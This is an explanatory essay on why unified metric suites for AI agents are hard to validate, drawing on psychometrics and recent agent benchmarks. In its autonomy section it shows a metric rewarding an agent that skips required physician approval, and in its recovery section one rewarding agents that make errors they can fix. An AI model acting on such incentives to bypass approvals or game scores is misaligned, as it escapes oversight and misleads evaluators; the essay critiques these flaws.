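# Task-agnostic evaluation of AI agents: why unified metric suites are hard to validate

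## What a metric suite is and what it means to validate one

A metric suite is a set of measures that evaluators report together for every AI agent they assess. The suite is task-agnostic if its measures are defined without reference to a particular kind of work, so that the same set can apply to an agent that answers customers and one that repairs software. To validate a suite is to gather evidence that its scores mean what their users take them to mean. Psychologists have worked on this problem since the first half of the twentieth century, mostly for tests of intelligence and personality, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

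### An agent that reviews insurance claims

An agent is an AI model that works through a task in several steps, using tools, with limited human help. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To review a health insurance claim, it must also open the policy file, look up the treatment, compare the amount with the limits of the cover and record a decision. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an agent's steps as a loop: the agent observes its environment, retrieves what it needs from memory, proposes an action, checks the proposal and executes it through a tool, which changes the environment for the next round.

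The scaffold is the software that runs this loop and gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also calls it an "agent harness". An agent's score always depends on both the model and the scaffold. If the scaffold's document reader garbles scanned invoices, the agent will misjudge claims that the same model could have handled with a better reader.

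A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The insurer could build one from 100 old claims for which its staff have settled the right decision. Anthropic distinguishes what an agent writes at the end of a run from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the scoring rule should check whether the reservation exists in the database. Likewise, the insurer's rule should check the decision recorded in the claims system.

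A metric is a single measure. *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (AlShikh, Ali and colleagues, 2025) proposes a suite of eleven. It illustrates the simplest, goal completion rate, with an agent that reviews 84 of 100 healthcare claims correctly and so scores 84%. Other metrics might record the share of steps that needed no human, the time per claim or the cost. An evaluator who wants one number can compute a composite index from several metrics or benchmarks, much as the Human Development Index combines several statistics into one figure per country. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which grades AI developers on openness, treats such indexes as a standard method of assessment and likens them to AI benchmarks.

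### Two meanings of "general"

People call an evaluation of agents "general" either because every agent faces the same tasks or because the same formulas apply to whatever tasks an agent does. These two kinds of evaluation support different comparisons.

The older approach is to give every agent the same tasks. WebArena does this with tasks on websites, and SWE-bench does it with problems in software repositories. The insurer does it on a small scale when it sends its 100 claims to five vendors. A difference between two agents' scores then cannot come from one having had easier tasks. But the scores cover only those tasks, so we cannot tell from a score on health claims how well an agent would handle legal contracts.

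When a metric suite standardises only the formulas, each organisation applies them to its own tasks. AlShikh and colleagues define the goal completion rate as the percentage of tasks completed successfully, and let the "task owners" decide what counts as success. An insurer may require a payout to be right to the cent, while a marketing team may count any draft that its manager accepts. If both report 84%, the two figures are hardly comparable, because the difficulty of the work and the standard of success differ. The insurer does, however, get a measure of performance on its own work. Evaluators can also apply common formulas to common tasks, which allows fair comparisons between agents on those tasks.

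### Reliability of a score

A score is reliable to the extent that it stays the same when an evaluator replaces the tasks, runs or graders with equivalent ones. The insurer's 84% came from one sample of 100 claims. If the claims are independent random draws and the agent's true rate is 84%, the score has a standard deviation of √(0.84 × 0.16 / 100), or about 3.7 percentage points. A rival that scored 80% on a different 100 claims may well be just as good. Scores also vary between runs, because models sample their outputs and tools sometimes fail, and between graders, because graders sometimes disagree.

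The reliability of a score differs from the reliability of an agent, which is how consistently the agent behaves. An agent might get any given claim right with probability 0.84, independently each time. Over ten thousand claims, its score will hardly change from one test to the next, so the score is highly reliable, but nobody can count on the agent to get a particular claim right.

A stable score need not be meaningful either. An automated grader biased towards long justifications will give them higher scores every time. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) places reliability and validity on a continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as different as possible. Running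 the same claims through the same automated checker twice mainly tests reliability. Comparing the checker's verdicts with those of experienced adjusters who read the files is closer to a test of validity.

### Kinds of evidence for validity

Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) gave the field its central term, "construct", meaning an attribute, such as anxiety proneness, that investigators postulate and assume is reflected in test performance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that a language model's capability is also a construct, because nobody can measure it directly the way one measures a person's height. "Competence at claims review" and "autonomy" are constructs too. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. Cronbach and Meehl held that investigators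 need it whenever no single outcome or defined body of tasks fully defines the quality being measured.

Content evidence shows that the tasks are a representative sample of the work the agent will handle. A benchmark of only routine dental claims lacks this evidence if the agent will also handle disputed hospital bills.

Criterion evidence compares the score with an outcome the evaluator cares about in its own right. An insurer would have such evidence if agents with higher benchmark scores later had fewer decisions overturned on appeal. Cronbach and Meehl call the evidence predictive if the outcome comes later than the score, and concurrent if the two are measured at about the same time. They remark that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, provided the block test predicts something useful.

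The criterion may be no better than the test. The insurer marks its agents against the adjusters' old decisions, which contain mistakes too. Cronbach and Meehl did not think this problem was fatal, and gave the thermometer as an example. People first trusted it because its readings roughly agreed with what felt hot to the touch. The readings then proved more regular than touch and fitted a theory of heat, so people came to trust the thermometer over touch. An agent metric could in principle come to be trusted over expert judgement in the same way, but it would also need to prove more regular than the experts and fit a theory of what it measures.

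Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same thing, as when an automated accuracy check and a blind panel of adjusters put the agents in the same order. Discriminant evidence is the lack of strong agreement between measures that should differ. If a metric of error recovery ranks agents exactly as the plain completion rate does, there is little reason to think it measures recovery. Campbell and Fiske required both kinds of evidence, since a test can fail by correlating too highly with tests of something else. Their classic case is a 1930s test of "social intelligence", in which the kind of exercise explained more of the correlation between subtests than the supposed trait did. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31, but they correlated at 0.31, 0.48 and 0.47 with subtests of mental alertness that used the same kind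 of exercise (memory, comprehension, vocabulary).

Something similar happens in AI. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and checked which benchmarks rank models similarly. A shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). On BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, the accuracy ranking resembled rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks. This may be because a model can miss a BBQ question through either prejudice or poor reasoning. For example, one question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage does not give enough information to tell. The study used single-turn tests of models, so its results do not show how agent benchmarks behave,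 but the same procedure would work on them.

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), brought these kinds of evidence together by treating validity as a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the test itself. The insurer's 84% might justify choosing one vendor over another without justifying the dismissal of the human reviewers. Messick also named two ways a measure can go wrong. It can leave out part of the construct, as the dental benchmark does, or it can pick up something irrelevant, which may push scores either way. The faulty document reader makes the claims harder for reasons unrelated to judging them, while the claims are easier than they should be for an agent whose model was trained on them. Whether a source of variation is irrelevant depends on the construct. The faulty reader should count against the agent when a buyer is assessing the whole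 agent, but not when someone is assessing only the model.

### One ability behind the scores, or a total made of parts

How much the metrics in a suite ought to agree depends on how they relate to the thing they stand for. In a reflective measure, one underlying ability causes all the scores. Edwards, in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* (2011), writes the model as

xᵢ = λᵢξ + δᵢ

where ξ is the construct, xᵢ is one of the scores, λᵢ (the loading) is the strength of the construct's effect on that score, and δᵢ is whatever is peculiar to the score, including random error. If everything has a variance of one and the δs are unrelated, two scores correlate at the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 imply a correlation of 0.56. The insurer would be in this position if a single skill at reading policies lay behind an agent's accuracy on dental, hospital and pharmacy claims.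 An agent that gained in the skill would improve on all three, and dropping the pharmacy claims would cost precision but leave the meaning of the score much as it was. Factor analysis, the usual statistical search for common dimensions, presupposes this picture.

A formative index runs the other way. Here the parts make up the total:

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + γ₃x₃

with η for the construct and the γs for the weights. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, give socioeconomic status as an example, with education, income and occupational prestige as its parts. A pay rise lifts a person's status without improving their education. They separate such cases, where the parts influence a quantity that they do not fully determine (so that the equation needs an error term), from composites, which are exact weighted sums and may combine things with little in common. Many writers call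 both formative. An index that adds up an agent's accuracy, autonomy and cost by a published formula is a composite, and there is no reason why its parts should correlate. An agent that refers doubtful claims to staff may well gain accuracy by giving up autonomy.

The weights then define what the combined score means. Suppose agent A decides 90% of claims correctly and completes 70% of its steps without help, while agent B manages 80% and 90%. With equal weights, A scores 80 and B scores 85. If accuracy counts three times as much as autonomy, A scores 85 and B scores 82.5. A ranks higher whenever accuracy has more than two thirds of the weight. No correlation between accuracy and autonomy, high or low, could show which order is right, because that depends on what a wrong decision costs the insurer compared with an hour of staff time. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and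 composite measurement models in social science research*, makes the general point that changing the components or their weights changes what a composite means as well as its value.

The data do not show whether a measure is reflective or formative. Edwards notes that low correlations may come from badly made reflective measures, and that the parts of a formative index may correlate by accident. Shared wording or a shared grader can also produce correlation. Bollen and Bauldry know of no definitive statistical test and instead suggest imagining that the construct changes and asking whether all the scores would have to change too.

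Refusal benchmarks show that the right way to combine scores depends on what the composite is meant to measure. Some reward a model for refusing harmful requests, while others check that it does not refuse harmless ones, and Desai and colleagues found that models good at one tend to be bad at the other. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) averaged three such benchmarks and found a mean correlation of −0.18 among them, so the shared signal partly cancelled out. Reversing one score, so that all three measured strictness, made the composite more coherent. This is the right fix for a reflective measure of strictness. But the reversed index is worse for a buyer who wants a model that refuses harmful requests and helps with the rest, because it rewards refusing harmless ones. For that buyer, these are two separate requirements, and the negative correlation between them describes how the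 models behave rather than a defect in the index.

Edwards rejects formative measurement. He argues that a total made of unlike parts is as ambiguous as a survey question that asks for one rating of three different things, because a reader cannot tell which of them changed. This seems right as an objection to calling the total an ability. The objection is weaker when the total is used openly as a decision rule, where the insurer has to pick one agent and uses the weights to express its priorities. Even then, the separate metrics should stay visible beside the total.

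Reflective and formative measures need different validation. For a reflective measure, the evaluator should check that the scores correlate positively, that they still do so when the scoring method changes, and that they are distinct from measures of other abilities. For a formative index, the evaluator should show that the parts cover what matters, that each belongs, that the weights are justified, and that the ranking survives reasonable changes to the weights. Requiring high internal correlation here could do harm, because it would lead the evaluator to discard the part that adds something new. Outside evidence also matters. The Apgar score for newborn babies, which Desai and colleagues mention as an exception to their own assumptions, adds up five signs that need not correlate, so its usefulness must rest on something other than their agreement. Edwards explains that an analyst cannot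 estimate the weights of a formative model with an error term from the parts alone, and must add at least two further measures that the construct influences. An insurer that wanted to estimate weights this way rather than choose them would need data on consequences, such as successful appeals and the cost of correcting errors.

### What any suite has to answer

Four questions follow for anyone who publishes a suite or relies on one.

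- Is each metric sound? The completion rate, for instance, should count decisions that are correct and on record, and the claims behind it should resemble the claims the agent will meet.
- Is the score stable? Another hundred claims, another run or another grader should leave the agents in roughly the same order.
- Is the combination justified? If the index stands for one ability, the metrics have to behave like effects of one ability. If it is a total of different goods, someone has to defend the weights.
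- Does the result predict anything outside the suite? For the insurer that might be overturned decisions or hours of staff time saved. More analysis of the suite's own scores cannot settle this, because the answer depends on outcomes that somebody has measured separately.

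## The case for one set of metrics for all agents, and the case against

Suppose the insurer that uses an agent to review claims also tries one in its call centre and another in its software team, and its managers want to judge all three by the same metrics. The debate over task-agnostic metrics is about whether they can, and what they would learn from the comparison.

### Why people want common metrics

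One budget has to cover all three agents, but a finance director can't easily compare them when the claims team reports accuracy, the call centre reports handling time and the software team reports the share of tests passed. If all three teams reported tasks completed, cost per completed task and minutes of staff time, the director could at least see where the money and staff time go.

Vendors also increasingly offer one agent for all of these jobs. *Ready For General Agents?*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, defines general agents by their capacity to work in unfamiliar environments. It quotes Anthropic as using Claude Code, originally a programming agent, for research, video creation and note-taking. It also compares small general agents with larger specialised ones. On SWE-bench, the specialised SWE-Agent solves 67% of the problems and the general Mini SWE-Agent solves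 65% using the same model. But Mini SWE-Agent costs $0.37 per task instead of about $2.50, and has 131 lines of code instead of 4,161. On ASTA Bench, a benchmark of scientific research, a 358-line general agent scores 44% at $0.31 per task, while a specialised system scores 53% at $3.40. The ASTA comparison is weaker evidence because the two agents ran on different models. A buyer who saw only the success rates would choose the specialised system both times, without knowing how much more it costs per task.

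Benchmarks from different domains rarely allow such comparisons. The three that *Ready For General Agents?* examines record success differently, as a reward of 1 in Tau-Bench (customer service), a "success" field in AppWorld (tasks across several apps) and a "resolved" flag in SWE-bench. Of the three, only Tau-Bench records cost or duration. Interfaces also differ between benchmarks. An agent exchanges messages with a user in Tau-Bench, clicks on a web page in WebArena and types commands in Terminal-Bench. An agent built for one of these needs extra engineering to run on the others, and different teams will do that engineering differently.

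Some shared test software already exists. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard runs nine benchmarks in one system, but each benchmark has its own agent set-up. Harbor can compare different agents across environments, but they must all work through a command line. *Ready For General Agents?* found no framework that could test any agent in any environment through the agent's own interface. *General Agent Evaluation*, by Bandel and colleagues, describes a first attempt at one, which pairs five agents with three language models on six benchmarks. The resulting Open Agent Leaderboard reports quality and cost for the whole agent, including its scaffold.

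A common vocabulary also reveals gaps that are easy to miss when each team chooses its own headings. If every evaluation report has a line for staff time and another for fairness between groups of customers, somebody will ask why a line is blank.

### Two attempts to unify the tasks

Some researchers go further than common metrics and put tasks from many domains into one test. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) built General AgentBench from 496 tasks sampled from seven existing benchmarks of search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Such benchmarks normally give an agent only the tools their own tasks need, but General AgentBench offers all the tools with every request, through one interface. Li and colleagues argue that this is closer to real use, because people do not say which category their request belongs to.

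They ran ten models from 2025 both ways. All ten had lower averages in the general setting, with relative falls from 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 fell from 60.9 to 47.1, and its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 shrank from 12.5 points to 2.1. A few individual scores rose, including Claude Sonnet 4.5's on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, which went from 16.2 to 23.1. Li and colleagues traced such gains to tools borrowed from other domains, such as one that searches a catalogue of AI models directly.

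So a domain benchmark may overstate how well an agent will perform when it later has to pick its own tools from a large set. This matters for a general office assistant, but less for the insurer's claims agent, which will always have the same few tools. For that agent, the narrower test may well be the better guide.

The overall ranking also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. Li and colleagues call Claude Sonnet 4.5 the strongest model overall, yet their published averages put GPT-5 ahead, 47.1 to 45.0. Those averages weight the four domains equally, so the only reasoning benchmark, on which GPT-5 does very well, counts for a quarter of the total. When recalculated from the same table with the seven benchmarks weighted equally, the averages put Claude Sonnet 4.5 ahead, 48.0 to 45.9.

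*OmniaBench* (2026), from teams at Huawei Cloud and Peking University, aims for much more breadth. It has 1,431 tasks in 90 broad domains and 354 narrower ones. The teams drew these domains from app stores, product documents and industry classifications. For each narrow domain, a web agent gathered information, people refined it, and the teams turned it into a simulated environment with its own tools and records. Evaluators use a rubric or code to grade each task as a pass or a fail, and they can break the results down by ten capabilities, such as planning and tool use.

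On a harder subset of 644 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 58.54% and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 57.14%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, so the 1.4-point gap is weak evidence for ranking one above the other. *OmniaBench* reports that scores differ clearly between domains and between capabilities, and that agents persistently struggle with planning, keeping to constraints and correcting course.

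OmniaBench covers so many domains that its full set averages only about four tasks per narrow domain, far too few for an insurer to judge how an agent would do on insurance. The subjects vary widely, but the environments all come from one construction process. Agreement across domains could therefore come partly from how the teams built and scored the tasks, as with the shared scoring formats that Desai and colleagues studied.

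### The same metric on different work

The main objection to common metrics is that each kind of work needs its own definition of success. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *EnterpriseVal*, propose an evaluation system for companies and apply it to an agent that drafts credit memos for a bank. They count a true statement as a hallucination if it comes from a source that the workflow does not permit, because the bank must be able to trace every claim. The same statement would be correct if the agent were answering a member of the public. The meaning of "general" also varies. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), a survey, describes two projects that both claim to generalise across households, though one tests handling objects indoors and the other tests finding a way around both indoors and outdoors.

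Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose the claims agent and an agent that drafts the insurer's newsletter both fail on 5% of tasks. An editor can fix a bad newsletter in a few minutes, but a patient whose claim the insurer wrongly rejects may go without treatment. Errors within one job can differ too. When Ali and colleagues check a draft against mandatory policy items, they give more weight to catching every requirement than to avoiding false alarms, because a missed requirement does the bank more harm.

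Another objection is to the claim that a benchmark can measure general ability at all. If someone drew a benchmark's tasks at random from a defined body of work, such as the claims filed last year, the score supports an estimate for the rest of that work. Nobody can draw a random sample from everything an agent might be asked to do, because that is not a defined body of work. Raji and colleagues raised this problem in 2021 about AI benchmarks that people treat as measures of general progress. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) cites them in warning that many benchmarks test abstract capabilities on artificial tasks, detached from the settings they imitate. More tasks help, but somebody still had to choose OmniaBench's 354 domains. The best reply is that a limited sample can support a wider conclusion if scores on very different tasks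 rise and fall together. Whether they do is an empirical question.

An average over different kinds of work can mislead even when every measurement in it is sound. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated rate between 1 August and 18 October was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. If 80% of a team's tasks were monitoring and 20% were writing serving code, its agents' overall success rate would be about 68%. With the proportions reversed, the same agents would have a rate of about 36%.

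OpenAI cautioned that some of the rise in success since March may come from changes in what researchers assign to agents. The gap between task types could also depend on what people delegate, if they hand over only the easier monitoring jobs. Still, the example partly supports common metrics. OpenAI could see the gap because it measured whether the agent finished without help on both kinds of work, though averaging the two results would hide it.

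### What published evaluations leave out

Two reviews have checked what researchers measure. For *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*, Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025) searched arXiv and Google Scholar for evaluations of agents from January 2023 to April 2025. Two reviewers screened 138 papers and kept 84. They recorded which of four kinds of metric each paper used.

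| Kind of metric | Examples | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | task success, accuracy, latency | 83% |
| Safety and governance | robustness, compliance | 53% |
| Human-centred | trust, usability, fit with workflow | 30% |
| Economic | cost savings, return on investment | 30% |

Only 15% of the papers used both technical and human-centred metrics, and 5% included evaluation of an agent over time. The coding was generous, since a paper was counted as including human-centred evaluation even if a language model stood in for the users.

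Some of the percentages are inconsistent. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues also report technical measures in 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry papers, and human-centred measures in 34% and 57%. Each overall share should lie between the academic and industry shares, but the overall shares of 83% for technical measures and 30% for human-centred measures are lower than both. The figures must rest on different definitions or different sets of papers. Technical measures are more common in every set of figures, so the imbalance looks real even if its exact size is uncertain.

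They also argue that this imbalance makes the industry's claims about productivity premature. The review cannot show that, because it counts what papers report and does not track any agents after deployment. The support comes from case studies, such as the drive-through ordering system that McDonald's tested with IBM and shut down after public mistakes. Such cases show that a system can do well in early tests and still fail with customers. But they were chosen because they failed, so they cannot show how often systems fail this way.

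Rystrøm and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether any existing benchmark would suit a public authority. They derived criteria from the literature on public administration. A benchmark should break work into tasks that depend on one another, as real procedures do. The tasks should be realistic and specific to the public sector, and the benchmark should report cost and fairness. They then collected about 1,300 papers and had a language model label them, after refining its instructions against 54 papers they had labelled by hand.

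No benchmark met all the criteria. Of the papers, 20.7% reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness, and only one reported both. Just eight benchmarks had both linked tasks and relevance to the public sector, in areas such as court administration and logistics.

The labelling was imperfect, but Rystrøm and colleagues remain confident in the negative result because the model was generally more lenient than they were. It was more lenient about linked tasks, accepting 27.3% of the papers when the human labellers accepted 8.8%. But it was stricter about public-sector relevance (15.2% against 23.5%), so it may have missed some suitable benchmarks. The human labellers also agreed only modestly with one another about fairness (0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement). Fairness metrics are so rare that this disagreement probably makes little difference, but the claim that no benchmark qualifies is less secure.

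Both reviews support both sides of the argument. Each found gaps by checking many different evaluations against one list of dimensions, as advocates of a common vocabulary recommend. A shared list would encourage more researchers to report cost and fairness, but someone who knows the work of a benefits office would still have to write realistic tasks for it.

### Convenience and validity

Much of the case for common metrics is about convenience. Using one budget sheet, one test harness and one set of field names would save effort even if the scores meant very little. Two of the arguments are about validity. The first is that when a vendor sells an agent on its ability to adapt to unfamiliar work, a test in one familiar domain leaves out part of the construct, the first of the two faults Messick described. The second is that a standard list of dimensions guards against the same fault, because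 an evaluator who omits staff time or fairness has to explain why.

The case against one set of metrics is nearly all about validity. Equal completion rates are not evidence of equal ability if two departments mean different things by success, and a high score on a handpicked list of tasks is not evidence of general ability. Some errors also do more harm than others, which affects what people do with a score. The insurer might measure a 5% error rate perfectly for both agents and still be right to accept it for newsletters and refuse it for claims. The opponents' alternative, separate tests for every department, takes a great deal of expert time.

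The two sides conflict less than they seem to. An organisation can use the same names, units and records for all its agents without claiming that equal scores mean equal ability. The validity objections apply when someone uses a single number to rank agents that do different work.

### Common dimensions with local thresholds

A middle position keeps the dimensions common and lets each use set its own definition of success and its own pass mark. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues suggest a small core, with one metric each for technical performance, human factors, stability over time and fit with the setting, to which each sector adds its own. EnterpriseVal works the idea out in more detail. Its metrics fall into six families:

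- fidelity to the sources
- usefulness
- efficiency
- reliability over repeated attempts
- compliance with rules
- human oversight, including how many planted errors the reviewers catch

Ali and colleagues base the amount of testing on how an agent is used. They grade its autonomy from 0 to 4 and the consequences of error from 1 to 4, then average the two grades and round up to get a level. A drafting assistant with autonomy 1 and consequences 3 gets level 2, which requires at least two attempts per task and a check that human graders agree.

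The business owner, the model owner and the risk department agree on a minimum and a target for each metric before they see any results. The company rejects an agent that misses any minimum, however well it does on the other metrics. An agent that meets every minimum but misses a target may run with extra checks, and the company may expand its use of an agent that reaches every target.

Ali and colleagues tried this in a global bank, where graders compared two models on credit memos.

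| Metric | Minimum | Target | Gemini 2.5 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited passages that the text uses | >65% | >70% | 88% | 76% |
| Key points captured | >50% | >55% | 99% | 96% |
| Irrelevant sentences | <50% | <55% | 23% | 28% |
| Unsupported sentences | <10% | <5% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Policy check, precision | >75% | >80% | 98% | 93% |
| Policy check, recall | >75% | >80% | 80% | 95% |

The bank had entered the limits for irrelevant sentences the wrong way round, an error that might have gone unnoticed if they hadn't been written down. Read literally, the rule lets Llama 4 expand but not Gemini 2.5, because Gemini's recall is exactly 80% and the target is more than 80%. Ali and colleagues say this difference is meaningless without a margin of error, and by their formula, telling the minimum from the target would take about 196 graded items per metric. The pilot recorded neither sample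 sizes nor agreement between graders.

Ali and colleagues also compute an index for ranking agents, separate from the pass marks. Each metric scores 0 at its minimum and 1 at its target, with a cap of 3. With equal weights, Llama 4 leads Gemini 2.5 by 2.59 to 2.45. They report that weights favouring fidelity put Gemini 2.5 ahead, 2.62 to 2.37. But their stated weights add up to 1.15, and applying them to the table gives a near tie, 2.75 for Gemini 2.5 and 2.76 for Llama 4. If the four smaller weights are reduced until the total is 1, Gemini 2.5 leads by 2.38 to 2.31. The choice of weights can still change which agent ranks first, but Gemini 2.5's lead is much smaller than the published one.

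The pilot shows that a bank can run such a process and that writing down thresholds exposes mistakes. It does not yet show that agents that pass later do better work, which Ali and colleagues list as a hypothesis to test.

The middle position also gives up part of what buyers wanted. Ali and colleagues accept that the index cannot compare agents across firms, because each firm sets its own thresholds and weights. They hope that similar institutions will independently choose similar thresholds, which could then become a reference for the sector. Until someone tests that, two banks that share EnterpriseVal's definitions still cannot tell whose agent is better unless they give both agents the same memos to write.

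## Eleven general-purpose metrics and what each one rewards

Under EnterpriseVal, each company sets its own thresholds. AlShikh and colleagues, who work at the AI company Writer, wanted a suite that needs less setup by each company. They tested their eleven metrics only on simulated agents, but the formulas alone show which behaviour would score well, and in several cases it isn't the behaviour a user would want.

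Some of the formulas involve tokens, the words and parts of words in which developers count and price the text that a model handles.

| Metric | Formula | What improves the score |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Completion Rate | completed tasks ÷ all tasks × 100 | more completed tasks, or a laxer definition of success |
| Autonomy Index | 1 − human interventions ÷ task steps | fewer interventions, or more steps |
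| Decision Turnaround Time | end time − start time | faster work |
| Cognitive Efficiency Score (lower is better) | (tokens + tool calls × token equivalent) ÷ completed tasks | less text and fewer tool calls per completed task |
| Tool Dexterity Index | sum of tool-use scores ÷ opportunities to use tools | the tools that experts would choose |
| Outcome Alignment Score | sum of evaluators' scores ÷ evaluations | output that evaluators rate highly |
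| Collaboration Quality Index | sum of interaction ratings ÷ collaborative tasks | people's satisfaction with the exchange |
| Multi-Step Task Resilience | tasks with a successful self-recovery ÷ multi-step tasks × 100 | more recoveries, which require errors |
| Chain Robustness Score | successful chains of three or more steps ÷ all such chains × 100 | long tasks without a wrong step |
| Adaptability Delta | score with a few examples − score with none | a high score with examples, or a low one without |
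| Business Impact Efficiency | value of the business result ÷ operating cost | more value, lower cost, or a generous conversion into dollars |

Several of these measures are familiar, and they are about as good as the judgements behind them. For the Tool Dexterity Index, three experts list the best sequence of tools for each task, so an agent that finds a better route may lose points for it. The Outcome Alignment Score gives correctness 40% of the weight, completeness 30%, relevance 20% and presentation 10%, each on a scale from 1 to 10. A claims decision that is wrong but otherwise faultless could therefore get 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.4 out of 10. A minimum score for correctness would fix that. Decision Turnaround Time leaves out the time an agent spends waiting for a person, which is fair to the agent, but a patient waiting for a decision cares about the total time.

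### Recovery from errors

Multi-Step Task Resilience is meant to measure how well an agent corrects itself. A task counts as a recovery if the agent met an error or ambiguity, dealt with it without human help and finished successfully. The formula divides the number of recoveries by the number of all multi-step tasks, including those in which nothing went wrong, so an agent that never meets an error or ambiguity scores 0%.

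Suppose two agents each review 40 claims, and a review fails only if the agent makes an error and doesn't recover from it.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 30 | 4 |
| Claims with a recovery | 24 | 4 |
| Claims completed correctly | 34 | 40 |
| Multi-Step Task Resilience | 60% | 10% |
| Recoveries ÷ errors | 80% | 100% |

The metric equals the error rate multiplied by the recovery rate, so Agent A scores 60% (75% × 80%) and Agent B scores 10% (10% × 100%), even though B makes errors in fewer tasks and recovers from all of them. An agent can raise its score by making more errors that it can fix, and it can reach 100% only by making an error in every task and recovering each time.

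The Chain Robustness Score penalizes recovered errors, which the resilience metric rewards. According to the appendix of AlShikh and colleagues, a chain succeeds only if every step is correct. In the example, A would get 25% for robustness and B would get 90%. If both metrics cover the same tasks and every recovery follows a wrong step, the two scores cannot add up to more than 100%. But the published scores for one simulated agent are 28.80% and 77.33%, which add up to 106.13%. Either some of its recoveries were from ambiguities that never led to a wrong step, or the simulation did not follow both rules.

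Dividing recoveries by errors avoids penalizing flawless runs, because they drop out of the calculation instead of scoring zero. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used this ratio in *How GUI Agents Fail* to evaluate agents that operate phone apps. They mapped the screens of ten apps, recorded when an agent left the valid routes to its goal, and counted how often it got back. Of the eleven models, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most tasks (63.9% with both detailed and concise instructions) but had the lowest recovery rate (56% with detailed instructions and 58% with concise ones). GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a small model for operating screens, completed 17% of the tasks with detailed instructions and recovered from 82% of its deviations.

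This could mean that GPT-5.6 Sol is bad at recovering, or that a strong agent avoids the easy mistakes and the ones it still makes are hard to undo. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for the difficulty of errors. They also count a return to a valid route as a recovery whatever happens next, and only 408 of the 1,301 runs that recovered from every deviation succeeded. AlShikh and colleagues' rule is better here because it also requires the task to succeed.

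To compare recovery fairly, evaluators can give every agent the same errors. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) takes mistakes that agents made on computer tasks, has experts correct any earlier, unrelated mistakes, and measures how often an agent succeeds from there. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) plants faults in an agent's tools and checks whether the agent reaches the same end state as in its own fault-free run, so an agent doesn't count as failing to recover on a task it could never do. But two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task agree only 63.3% of the time, so an agent unaffected by the faults would appear to recover in fewer than two thirds of cases.

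All of these designs require someone to choose the errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a claim about recovery must state the faults, the workload and the software configuration, because earlier experiments found that each affects the result. The better denominator corrects the calculation, but a recovery rate reported without a description of the task and its errors is still weak evidence of how the agent would recover elsewhere.

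### Autonomy

For the Autonomy Index, AlShikh and colleagues log three kinds of intervention: requests for clarification, corrections of errors, and approval gates, where a human must authorise an action. All three lower the score equally. An agent that never asks for clarification or approval gets a perfect 1.0 as long as nobody corrects it, even if it guesses wrong.

For a health insurer in California, the highest-scoring behaviour can be illegal. DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024) reports that the state enacted a law on AI in insurers' reviews of treatment requests on 28 September 2024. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) allows only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed health professional to deny or modify such a request for reasons of medical necessity. In a ten-step review, an agent that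 refers one proposed denial to a physician scores 0.90, but it would score 1.00 if it issued the denial itself.

The number of steps affects the score as much as the number of interventions. Five interventions in 50 steps give 0.90, and five in 100 steps give 0.95, so an agent could look more independent if its log split each step in two. AlShikh and colleagues guard against this by having independent reviewers divide the tasks into steps with a standard rubric. That works when agents do the same task, but not when they do different ones. One approval lowers the score by 0.10 for a ten-step claim and by only 0.02 for a 50-step audit, even though a person was needed once in each.

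Counting interventions can still be useful, because a drop in the count can reflect a real improvement. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that human interventions in its own staff's Claude Code sessions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled.

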